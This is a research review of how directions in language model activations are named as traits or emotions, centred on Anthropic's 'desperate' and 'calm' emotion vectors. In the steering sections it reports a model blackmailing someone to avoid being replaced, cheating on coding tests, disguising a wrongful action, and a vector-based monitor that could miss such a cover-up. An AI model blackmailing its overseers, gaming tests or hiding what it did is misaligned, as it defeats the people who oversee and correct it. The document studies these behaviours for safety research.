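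Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They concern representations of truth, but researchers can adapt them to the "anxious" direction:

- Accuracy: the direction gives the right answer in clear cases.
- Coherence: it gives matching answers for "Maya was more anxious than Tom" and "Tom was less anxious than Maya", and opposite answers for a statement and its negation.
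- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for exams, surgery and money.
- Use: it guides what the model writes.

Accuracy alone is a weak standard because a probe can give the right answers on a test set by tracking a different property. For example, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" may fit the same statements. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a truth probe that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts, and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe for anxiety might instead track whether a reader would expect the person to be anxious, so the test should include people who are calm before a dangerous operation.

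The uniformity standard is also hard to meet. If a direction's sign flips when the topic changes, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different way of encoding the belief. The "factuality" direction that reversed for claims about chakras would fail.

These criteria apply to the claim that a model represents anxiety, and they don't settle whether it has an anxious disposition. A man's anxiety can make him check the door twice without representing anxiety. Similarly, if the reading on Aamir and Bin Adil's "capitulation" direction is high but the model holds firm, the prediction that it would give in has failed. It isn't clear that the model has misrepresented anything. The direction may help make the model give in, in which case "tendency to capitulate" would describe it better than "representation of capitulation".

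### Human words, shorthand or new words?

Some researchers think human words can describe models because models learned from human writing. To predict what Tony Soprano will say next, a model has to learn much of what readers know about his character. Developers then train the model to play an Assistant, which is one more character. On this view, the words that describe people in books should also describe the Assistant. Anthropic has made a similar case for using psychological vocabulary. Geng and colleagues found a close match between a model's trait directions and human ratings of fictional characters, which we would expect if this view is right.

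Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject the stronger claim that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. They expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, and they cite a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts. Their argument is stronger for Go than for personality, because a model could be superhuman at Go and still use an ordinary human concept of shyness when it writes a shy character. But learning to portray human characters doesn't show that the network's own lasting tendencies match human categories.

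Another view is that trait words are only useful shorthand for behaviour. "Agreeable" would mean that a model tends to give way, soften criticism and offer help, whatever happens inside it. This view has a long tradition. Herrmann and Levinstein note that decision theorists infer people's beliefs from their choices, and that people explained one another by beliefs and desires long before anyone could look inside a brain. Harding leaves open the possibility that talk of representation in language models is entirely misleading, but someone who believed that could still call a model agreeable.

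However, a trait word used as shorthand has to predict behaviour, and the Big Five self-reports in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* hardly did so. Someone who holds the shorthand view could reply that researchers should base the word on observed behaviour instead of self-reports. But the direction would then only be a predictor of agreeable behaviour, and calling it "agreeableness" would add a claim about the model's internals that the shorthand view doesn't support.

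Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because the behavioural evidence was so limited. In 2024, they wrote that language models did not engage in long-term planning. Models now carry out long coding tasks, which give researchers many more decisions to observe, so the case for judging models by behaviour is stronger.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words to describe models. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar name encourages researchers to see the human concept they were hoping for. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out. They also think people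 can learn unfamiliar concepts. In earlier work, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may always be possible to describe something by combining existing words, but argue that a long description would be cumbersome. If people had no word for "house" and had to describe one each time, they would struggle to talk about houseboats.

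A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), added a new word to the vocabulary of Google's small Gemma-3-4B model and trained only that word's vector, leaving the rest of the model frozen. In one case, the training examples asked for "a [new word] answer" and supplied flattering replies. On a scale of 1 to 10 for flattery, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's normal replies an average of 1.6 and the training replies 8.5. With the new word in the prompt, the model closed 103% of that gap, so it flattered slightly more than the examples did. The researchers then asked the model to explain the word and put its explanation in the prompt instead. A long explanation closed 100% of the gap, but the first one-word synonym it gave closed only 17%.

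Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. Gemma's synonyms for a word that meant "in a single sentence" included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. An English word can therefore affect a model in a way that its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest, so researchers have reason to be careful when they use trait adjectives in prompts to build directions. The experiment shows that researchers can teach a model a new word for a human concept. It is much weaker evidence that models have personality traits with no human name, because flattery and brevity already have English names.

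### A questionnaire built for language models

Juan Manuel Contreras tried to find such traits by starting from what models do. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of 240 of the items gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Nearly the same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and they mostly reappeared when Contreras left out one developer's models at a time.

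The largest correlation between these factors and the models' Big Five scores was 0.53, and none remained significant after a correction for making 25 comparisons. Contreras concludes that the factors are distinct from the Big Five, but the evidence for this is limited. With only 25 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant after the correction, and a correlation of 0.53 would still mean that two scores share 28% of their variance. Responsiveness drew on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour the items covered. Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor, and it may be the machine equivalent of a halo effect.

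The new questionnaire didn't predict behaviour much better than the old ones. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. A panel of three language models rated all the replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample. The people and the panel agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though even that could be due to chance. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

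Asking models about human traits therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between their self-reports and their behaviour. The gap is stronger evidence against self-reports than against new constructs, since the human raters could see stable differences in how guarded the models were. Researchers could use those ratings to build a "guardedness" direction and test whether it predicts new behaviour better than a direction for a Big Five trait.

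They would first have to check that guardedness describes variation within a single model, because Contreras found the factors by comparing 25 models. Models that add more disclaimers may also refuse more requests, so that both behaviours count as signs of guardedness. But within one model, a disclaimer may replace a refusal, and the two would then be negatively correlated across conversations, like Ana's speed and accuracy.

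## Are emotion vectors about emotion?

The word "desperate" describes a person's current state without comparing them with other people, so it could in principle apply to a single model. In the most extensive study of emotion directions, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in April 2026 that adding a "desperate" vector to the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it cheat and blackmail more often. They described the model as exhibiting "functional emotions".

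### Anthropic's case for emotion words

Their argument starts from the view that the Assistant is one more character the model has learned to write. Developers can't specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Concepts it learned from desperate characters in novels could then shape what the Assistant does.

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and arise from the model's internal representation of that emotion concept. They stress that this implies nothing about experience. They also argue that role-playing is no reason to dismiss functional emotions, because the model does its work by playing the Assistant, and whatever it represents about that character can affect the work.

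This is a good reason to look for emotion concepts, but it doesn't show that a particular vector represents one. The researchers note that the same method would produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness. They studied emotions because Assistants often express enthusiasm or concern but rarely claim to be hungry.

### From stories to vectors

Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each of 171 emotion words on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. The researchers recorded activations about two thirds of the way through the model and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted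 the overall average to get a vector. Finally, they removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in neutral dialogues, using enough directions to cover half of that variance.

Using the same topics for every emotion is a good control, because whatever an eviction notice contributes to the activations appears in the calm stories as well as the desperate ones and mostly cancels. But the stories also can't use emotion words. A writer who can't use "desperate" will often show a character running out of money, time or choices, so the vector may represent those circumstances as much as the feeling.

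### Tests on new material

The vectors also worked on text that wasn't used to build them. In a large collection of documents, the passages with the highest readings for each vector illustrated the matching emotion. The "desperate" vector raised the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The matching vectors generally had high readings on twelve prompts that evoked emotions without naming them, such as one from a user with no job or savings who has just received an eviction notice. The "loving" vector rose for all twelve, perhaps because the model was about to write a sympathetic reply.

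Another test changed only the dose in a user's message. The user says that they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose. The rest of the wording is identical, so shared vocabulary is a poor explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the reading to the model's assessment of the situation. But nobody in the conversation is terrified, and "danger" would describe the reading at least as well as "terrified".

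The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect which activities the model prefers. They listed 64 activities, from formatting data to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The "blissful" reading on an activity's description correlated with its score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. The researchers then added vectors at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's reading and preference strongly predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

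That figure is weak evidence for any one name. If the vectors share a general good-bad factor, or valence, and only this factor affects preferences, the vectors with the most of it will both correlate best with preferences and shift them the most, even if nothing else about the names is right. The experiment is good evidence that the vectors contain valence and that valence affects the model's choices. But because the researchers steered at the words describing the activities, they may have changed how the model represented the activity rather than anything like a mood.

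The vectors' main axes are consistent with this. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, the first principal component correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check and expect simple word embeddings to give a similar result. As with Llama, the match doesn't show that these are the model's own axes.

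### Whose emotion do the vectors follow?

In eight conversations, the user's mood differed from the mood of a suitable reply. Emotion vector readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with readings just before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply correlated much more strongly with those during it (r = 0.87), so they seem to reflect what the model is about to write.

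Sofroniew and colleagues also built vectors from dialogues. They found that the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotion, but changed little depending on whether the speaker was a human, the Assistant or "Person 1". They found no emotion vectors specific to the Assistant, although they can't rule out that some exist.

Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a lasting emotional state. A model wrote dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and the researchers trained a probe to identify the emotion from 15 options. The probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents with the highest readings on the probe had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected that it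 had learned quirks of its training data.

Readings on the original emotion vectors can change from phrase to phrase, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A model might still track the Assistant's mood by attending to earlier tokens when needed, in which case no single activation would have to represent the mood throughout.

### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

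The best-known experiments put the Assistant under pressure. In one, it works for a fictional company, learns that someone will soon replace it, and has access to that person's secret. In another, it must write code to pass tests that no honest solution can pass. The table shows how often it misbehaved when the researchers steered with a vector about 5% as long as a typical activation.

| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
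|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on one coding task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The blackmail experiment used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

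Discriminant validity requires comparisons with neighbouring states, and here they make the name "desperate" more plausible. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" doesn't come from unpleasantness alone. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

Without steering, the "desperate" reading rose during a coding task as the model's attempts failed, and fell once a cheating solution passed. It was also higher in versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail. However, it rose sharply when the model read another character's message begging a colleague to keep the secret. A high reading can therefore reflect somebody else's desperation.

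### Situations instead of emotions

Peiris (2026) offers a rival interpretation in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. On this view, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, how likely someone is to be watching, and whether the consequences are reversible. It then does what usually follows such a situation in its training text. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation will overlap with the model's representation of running out of options.

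A toy example shows how this could produce Anthropic's results. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures how few options remain and the second measures how much there is to hide from an observer. Neither is an emotion. Stories about desperation raise only the first, so the "desperate" vector is (1, 0). A model that keeps failing at a task has the activation (4, 0) and a "desperate" reading of 4. When it finds a shortcut, its activation falls to (1, 0) and the reading to 1. Adding the vector makes the model act as if it had no options left, so steering would work too. But a model covering up a violation might have the activation (0, 4) and a reading of zero, so a monitor that relied on the vector would miss the cover-up.

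Peiris's main evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In experiments on destructive actions, steering towards positive emotions made such actions more common. Steering towards negative emotions such as paranoia, or towards a "perfectionist" persona, made the model stop and think. Peiris argues that an emotion and a personality trait have the same effect because both move the model into a careful, risk-aware context. That is possible, but different causes often have the same effect. For example, a roofer may work carefully out of fear of falling or out of professional pride.

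In the second finding, the model attempted a proof that it could not complete. Its "desperate" reading rose during genuine attempts, dropped when it settled on a trivial answer, and rose briefly when it doubted that the answer would succeed. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. People are often satisfied with wrong answers too, because their emotions depend on how they see a situation rather than on whether they are right. Peiris nevertheless considers the model's satisfaction anomalous if the vectors track emotions, because the model had achieved nothing.

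Peiris also sees a conflict between the two findings, since negative emotion prevents destructive actions in one and precedes cheating in the other. They conflict only if all unpleasant emotions should have the same effect. Fear often holds people back while desperation drives them to take risks, and "sad" and "desperate" had opposite effects on blackmail in Sonnet 4.5. Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that a theory is hard to disprove if it can explain every outcome with a different emotion. The same objection applies to explaining every outcome with a different situation, unless someone specifies the situations in advance.

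In a third group of episodes, the model did something it shouldn't have and disguised it. Autoencoder features with labels such as "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion" were active. A tool that translates activations into words described the cover-up in purely strategic terms. The system card gives no emotion readings for these episodes, so they leave the question open.

The vectors' meaning may also differ between models. In the models that the system card compares, emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but only inconsistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). The card interprets the readings as engagement rather than positive feeling. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, pleasant emotions such as "blissful" predicted preferences well.

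### Does composed cheating count against the name?

When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" on the coding task, it cheated more often, but its writing didn't sound desperate. Steering it away from "calm" also led to cheating, and its writing then had capital letters and agitated self-interruptions. Peiris argues that if desperation were causing the cheating, more of it should make the model visibly desperate.

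This is weak evidence against the name, since a student who cheats because they are about to fail an exam will also try to look relaxed. The composure was also specific to the coding task, since the same vector made the model's reasoning frantic in the blackmail scenario. Peiris later gets the coding result backwards, saying that steering changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour.

Calm cheating doesn't support the name "desperation" either, because the assessment that no honest solution will work would explain it without any reference to emotion. If frantic blackmail and calm cheating both count as signs of desperation, tone can't be evidence for or against the name. To use tone as evidence, researchers would have to say beforehand when desperation should be visible in it.

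The two interpretations also differ less than Peiris suggests. According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise from how people evaluate their situation, and judging that few options remain is part of being desperate. The question is then what an emotion adds to that judgment. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's findings with emotions in biological systems, where an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation. It concludes that Claude's representations change the output without producing this kind of reorganisation. It also notes that Claude's emotions have consistent, discrete representations, whereas the neural signature of a human emotion varies. The Mythos Preview experiments complicate the first conclusion, because steering changed how much the model deliberated before acting as well as what it did.

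### What would separate the two interpretations?

Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the episodes of concealment. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, the emotion vectors are missing something important for safety. Researchers could also measure how close the concealment features lie to the emotion vectors. The system card reports this measurement for an unsafe-code feature, which has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with its ten nearest emotion vectors. Peiris also suggests checking whether autoencoder features become active before the "desperate" reading rises in the episodes of failure and cheating.

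The first test would be useful for monitoring a model, but it wouldn't settle what the vectors represent. They could stay flat during concealment even if they represent functional emotions, since people can hide things without strong feelings. They could also rise if they represent the situation instead, since covering something up may leave the model few options. Timing wouldn't settle the question either, because if desperation arises from an assessment of the situation, the assessment should come first on both views.

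Stories that separate the situation from the feeling would address the name more directly.

| | The character is desperate | The character is not desperate |
|---|---|---|
| Few options left | A climber on a ledge with no rope, shouting for help | A chess player with one legal move left, thinking about lunch |
| Many options left | A graduate with six job offers, sobbing that every choice will ruin her life | A tourist choosing between cafés |

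If the "desperate" vector represents the feeling, its readings should depend mainly on whether a story's character feels desperate, and if it represents a lack of options, they should depend mainly on whether the character has options left. To test this, researchers would need many stories for all four combinations of feeling and options, with similar stakes and vocabulary. They could then build one vector from the difference in feeling and another from the difference in options, and see which of them makes a model cheat.

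### Emotion without emotion words

A vector might also respond to emotion words rather than to emotions. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short texts to help researchers rule this out. They include 192 pairs of emotional and neutral texts, covering eight emotions. The emotional texts in these pairs never name their emotion. In one, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he looks at the same kind of statement and finds that the balance has grown by 4%. The set also includes 48 milder emotional texts and 48 vivid descriptions of things like a lathe cutting brass, so that researchers can check whether a probe just detects rich narrative.

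The emotional texts contained slightly fewer words from a standard emotion lexicon than the neutral ones did. A language model trained to classify emotions gave the emotional texts a higher probability of being emotional than the neutral ones (0.44 against 0.24), but identified the right emotion only 5% of the time, compared with 83% for texts that contain emotion words. Larger models do better. In an earlier study with 96 such texts, Keeman found that probes on six Llama and Gemma models separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly, and that identifying the particular emotion was only slightly harder without emotion words.

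Keeman lists Anthropic's stories among the materials that mark emotions with words, although the prompt for those stories forbids this. Keeman's matched pairs are still useful because they control for much more than that ban does. But they can't show whether Peiris or Anthropic is right, because each pair removes the emotion by changing the situation, for example from betrayal to routine banking. A direction for betrayal would therefore separate the two texts as well as a direction for rage. Keeman also wrote all the texts alone, so they may share one writer's idea of how each emotion looks.

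### Replications in open models

Several researchers have repeated parts of the Anthropic study on models with public weights. The closest replication is *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026). Hollowell had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model that has not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in which each model read stories written by both. The table shows how well the first two principal components matched human ratings of valence and arousal.

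| Model | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Valence clearly isn't specific to Claude. The comparison slightly favors the smaller models, because the last four rows give the best result from any layer, while the first two give the result from a layer two thirds of the way through the model. With Apertus's stories, the valence correlation in Gemma-4-E4B fell close to zero by layer 18 of 42, so a researcher who looked only at the two-thirds point would have found little correlation.

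The results for arousal depend heavily on which model wrote the stories. Both small models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference probably comes from the text rather than from a match between the model reading the stories and the model that wrote them. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal.

Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, despite a correlation of 0.67, because the result disappears in earlier layers and when the analysis uses fewer emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation dropped to 0.43. This helps explain why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal in Llama.

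Much of the structure exists before the model does any processing. Hollowell repeated the analysis with Gemma's fixed word vectors alone. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and valence matched human ratings at 0.48, though arousal was nearly absent at 0.18. The vocabulary of the stories produces much of the same pattern, so finding that similar emotions have similar vectors is little evidence that a model understands emotions.

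The "desperate" vector did poorly in one of Hollowell's checks. Most of the ordinary passages where it read highest had no relevant emotional content, and the readings often peaked on words such as "don't" and "couldn't". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Of the 171 vectors, 53% had their highest reading on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a grammatical word. Random directions did this even more often, and Hollowell found that the emotion vectors usually respond across whole emotional passages even when the peak is in an odd place. Still, someone naming Gemma's "desperate" direction from its top examples would probably have chosen another word.

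### Sentiment and faces

The effects of emotion vectors could also come from plain positive and negative sentiment. Khan, Ather and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026) with two small Qwen2.5 models. They built eight emotion directions, including joy, anger and fear, from short human-labelled texts. Using only the readings on these directions, they classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy.

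Khan and colleagues removed all eight emotion directions from the models' activations and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random dimensions. When they scaled the removals to change the activations by the same amount, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random ones. On film reviews the extra loss was about 0.6 points, and no effect was significant after correction for multiple tests. Without scaling, the loss on tweets was 9 to 10 points for the emotion directions and less than 1 for random ones, but the emotion directions carry much more of the activation, so removing them changes it more. The emotion directions also captured 41% to 67% of a separately trained sentiment direction. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a "uniquely emotional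 mechanism".

Work on images gives the emotion interpretation more support. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu et al., 2026) compared vectors from stories with vectors from pictures, including photographs of faces, for six basic emotions in three models that accept both text and images. The story and picture vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. But for most kinds of image, a rotation that aligned the two sets of vectors for five emotions also brought the sixth pair closer than chance would. Adding a story vector while a model processed an image of a face changed which emotion it identified, about as strongly as adding a vector from faces did. Steering one of the models with face vectors changed its classification of emotion for 47% of images but its classification of gender for only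 2%.

These results bear on Peiris's argument because a photograph of a frightened face usually shows no predicament. If story vectors represented only the characters' circumstances, we would have little reason to expect them to correspond to vectors from faces. The steering result alone is weaker evidence, since the fear vector also shifted judgments towards "dangerous", and a direction for threat might lead a model to describe a face as afraid. Xing and colleagues did not include "desperate", which has no standard facial expression and may depend on circumstances much more than fear does.

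### The case of "desperate"

The first section distinguished three claims that people can make by naming a direction. The weakest is that the direction tracks text about desperation. The top passages, the words the vector promotes and the eviction prompt support this claim well in Sonnet 4.5, but the support is poor in Gemma 2.

The next claim is that the direction represents a general concept, no matter whom it applies to. Sonnet 4.5 uses much the same vectors for users, fictional characters and the Assistant, and the readings don't depend on emotion words. This evidence suggests that the direction represents something general, but doesn't show whether that is desperation or a lack of options. "Desperate situation" is a safer name than "desperation" because it covers both.

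The claim that the desperation vector measures a state or disposition of the model itself has the least support. Steering with the vector changed behaviour in two very different settings, and steering away from it reduced blackmail and cheating below their normal rates, so this part of the activation influences what the Assistant does. But the readings are momentary, they also rise when other people are desperate, and a search for a lasting state found none.

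The closest thing to a test of disposition is a comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on the same prompts. Training as an assistant raised readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic", and the shift was consistent across neutral and challenging prompts. But Sofroniew and colleagues took these readings just before the reply, so the readings may reflect the tone of the coming reply. They also don't highlight a change in "desperate".

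They suggest that developers could monitor deployed models for high readings on emotion vectors such as "desperate". A high reading during a coding session would be a good reason to check the code for shortcuts, whether the vector represents a feeling or a lack of options. A low reading would offer little reassurance, because a model can also misbehave when it has plenty of options.
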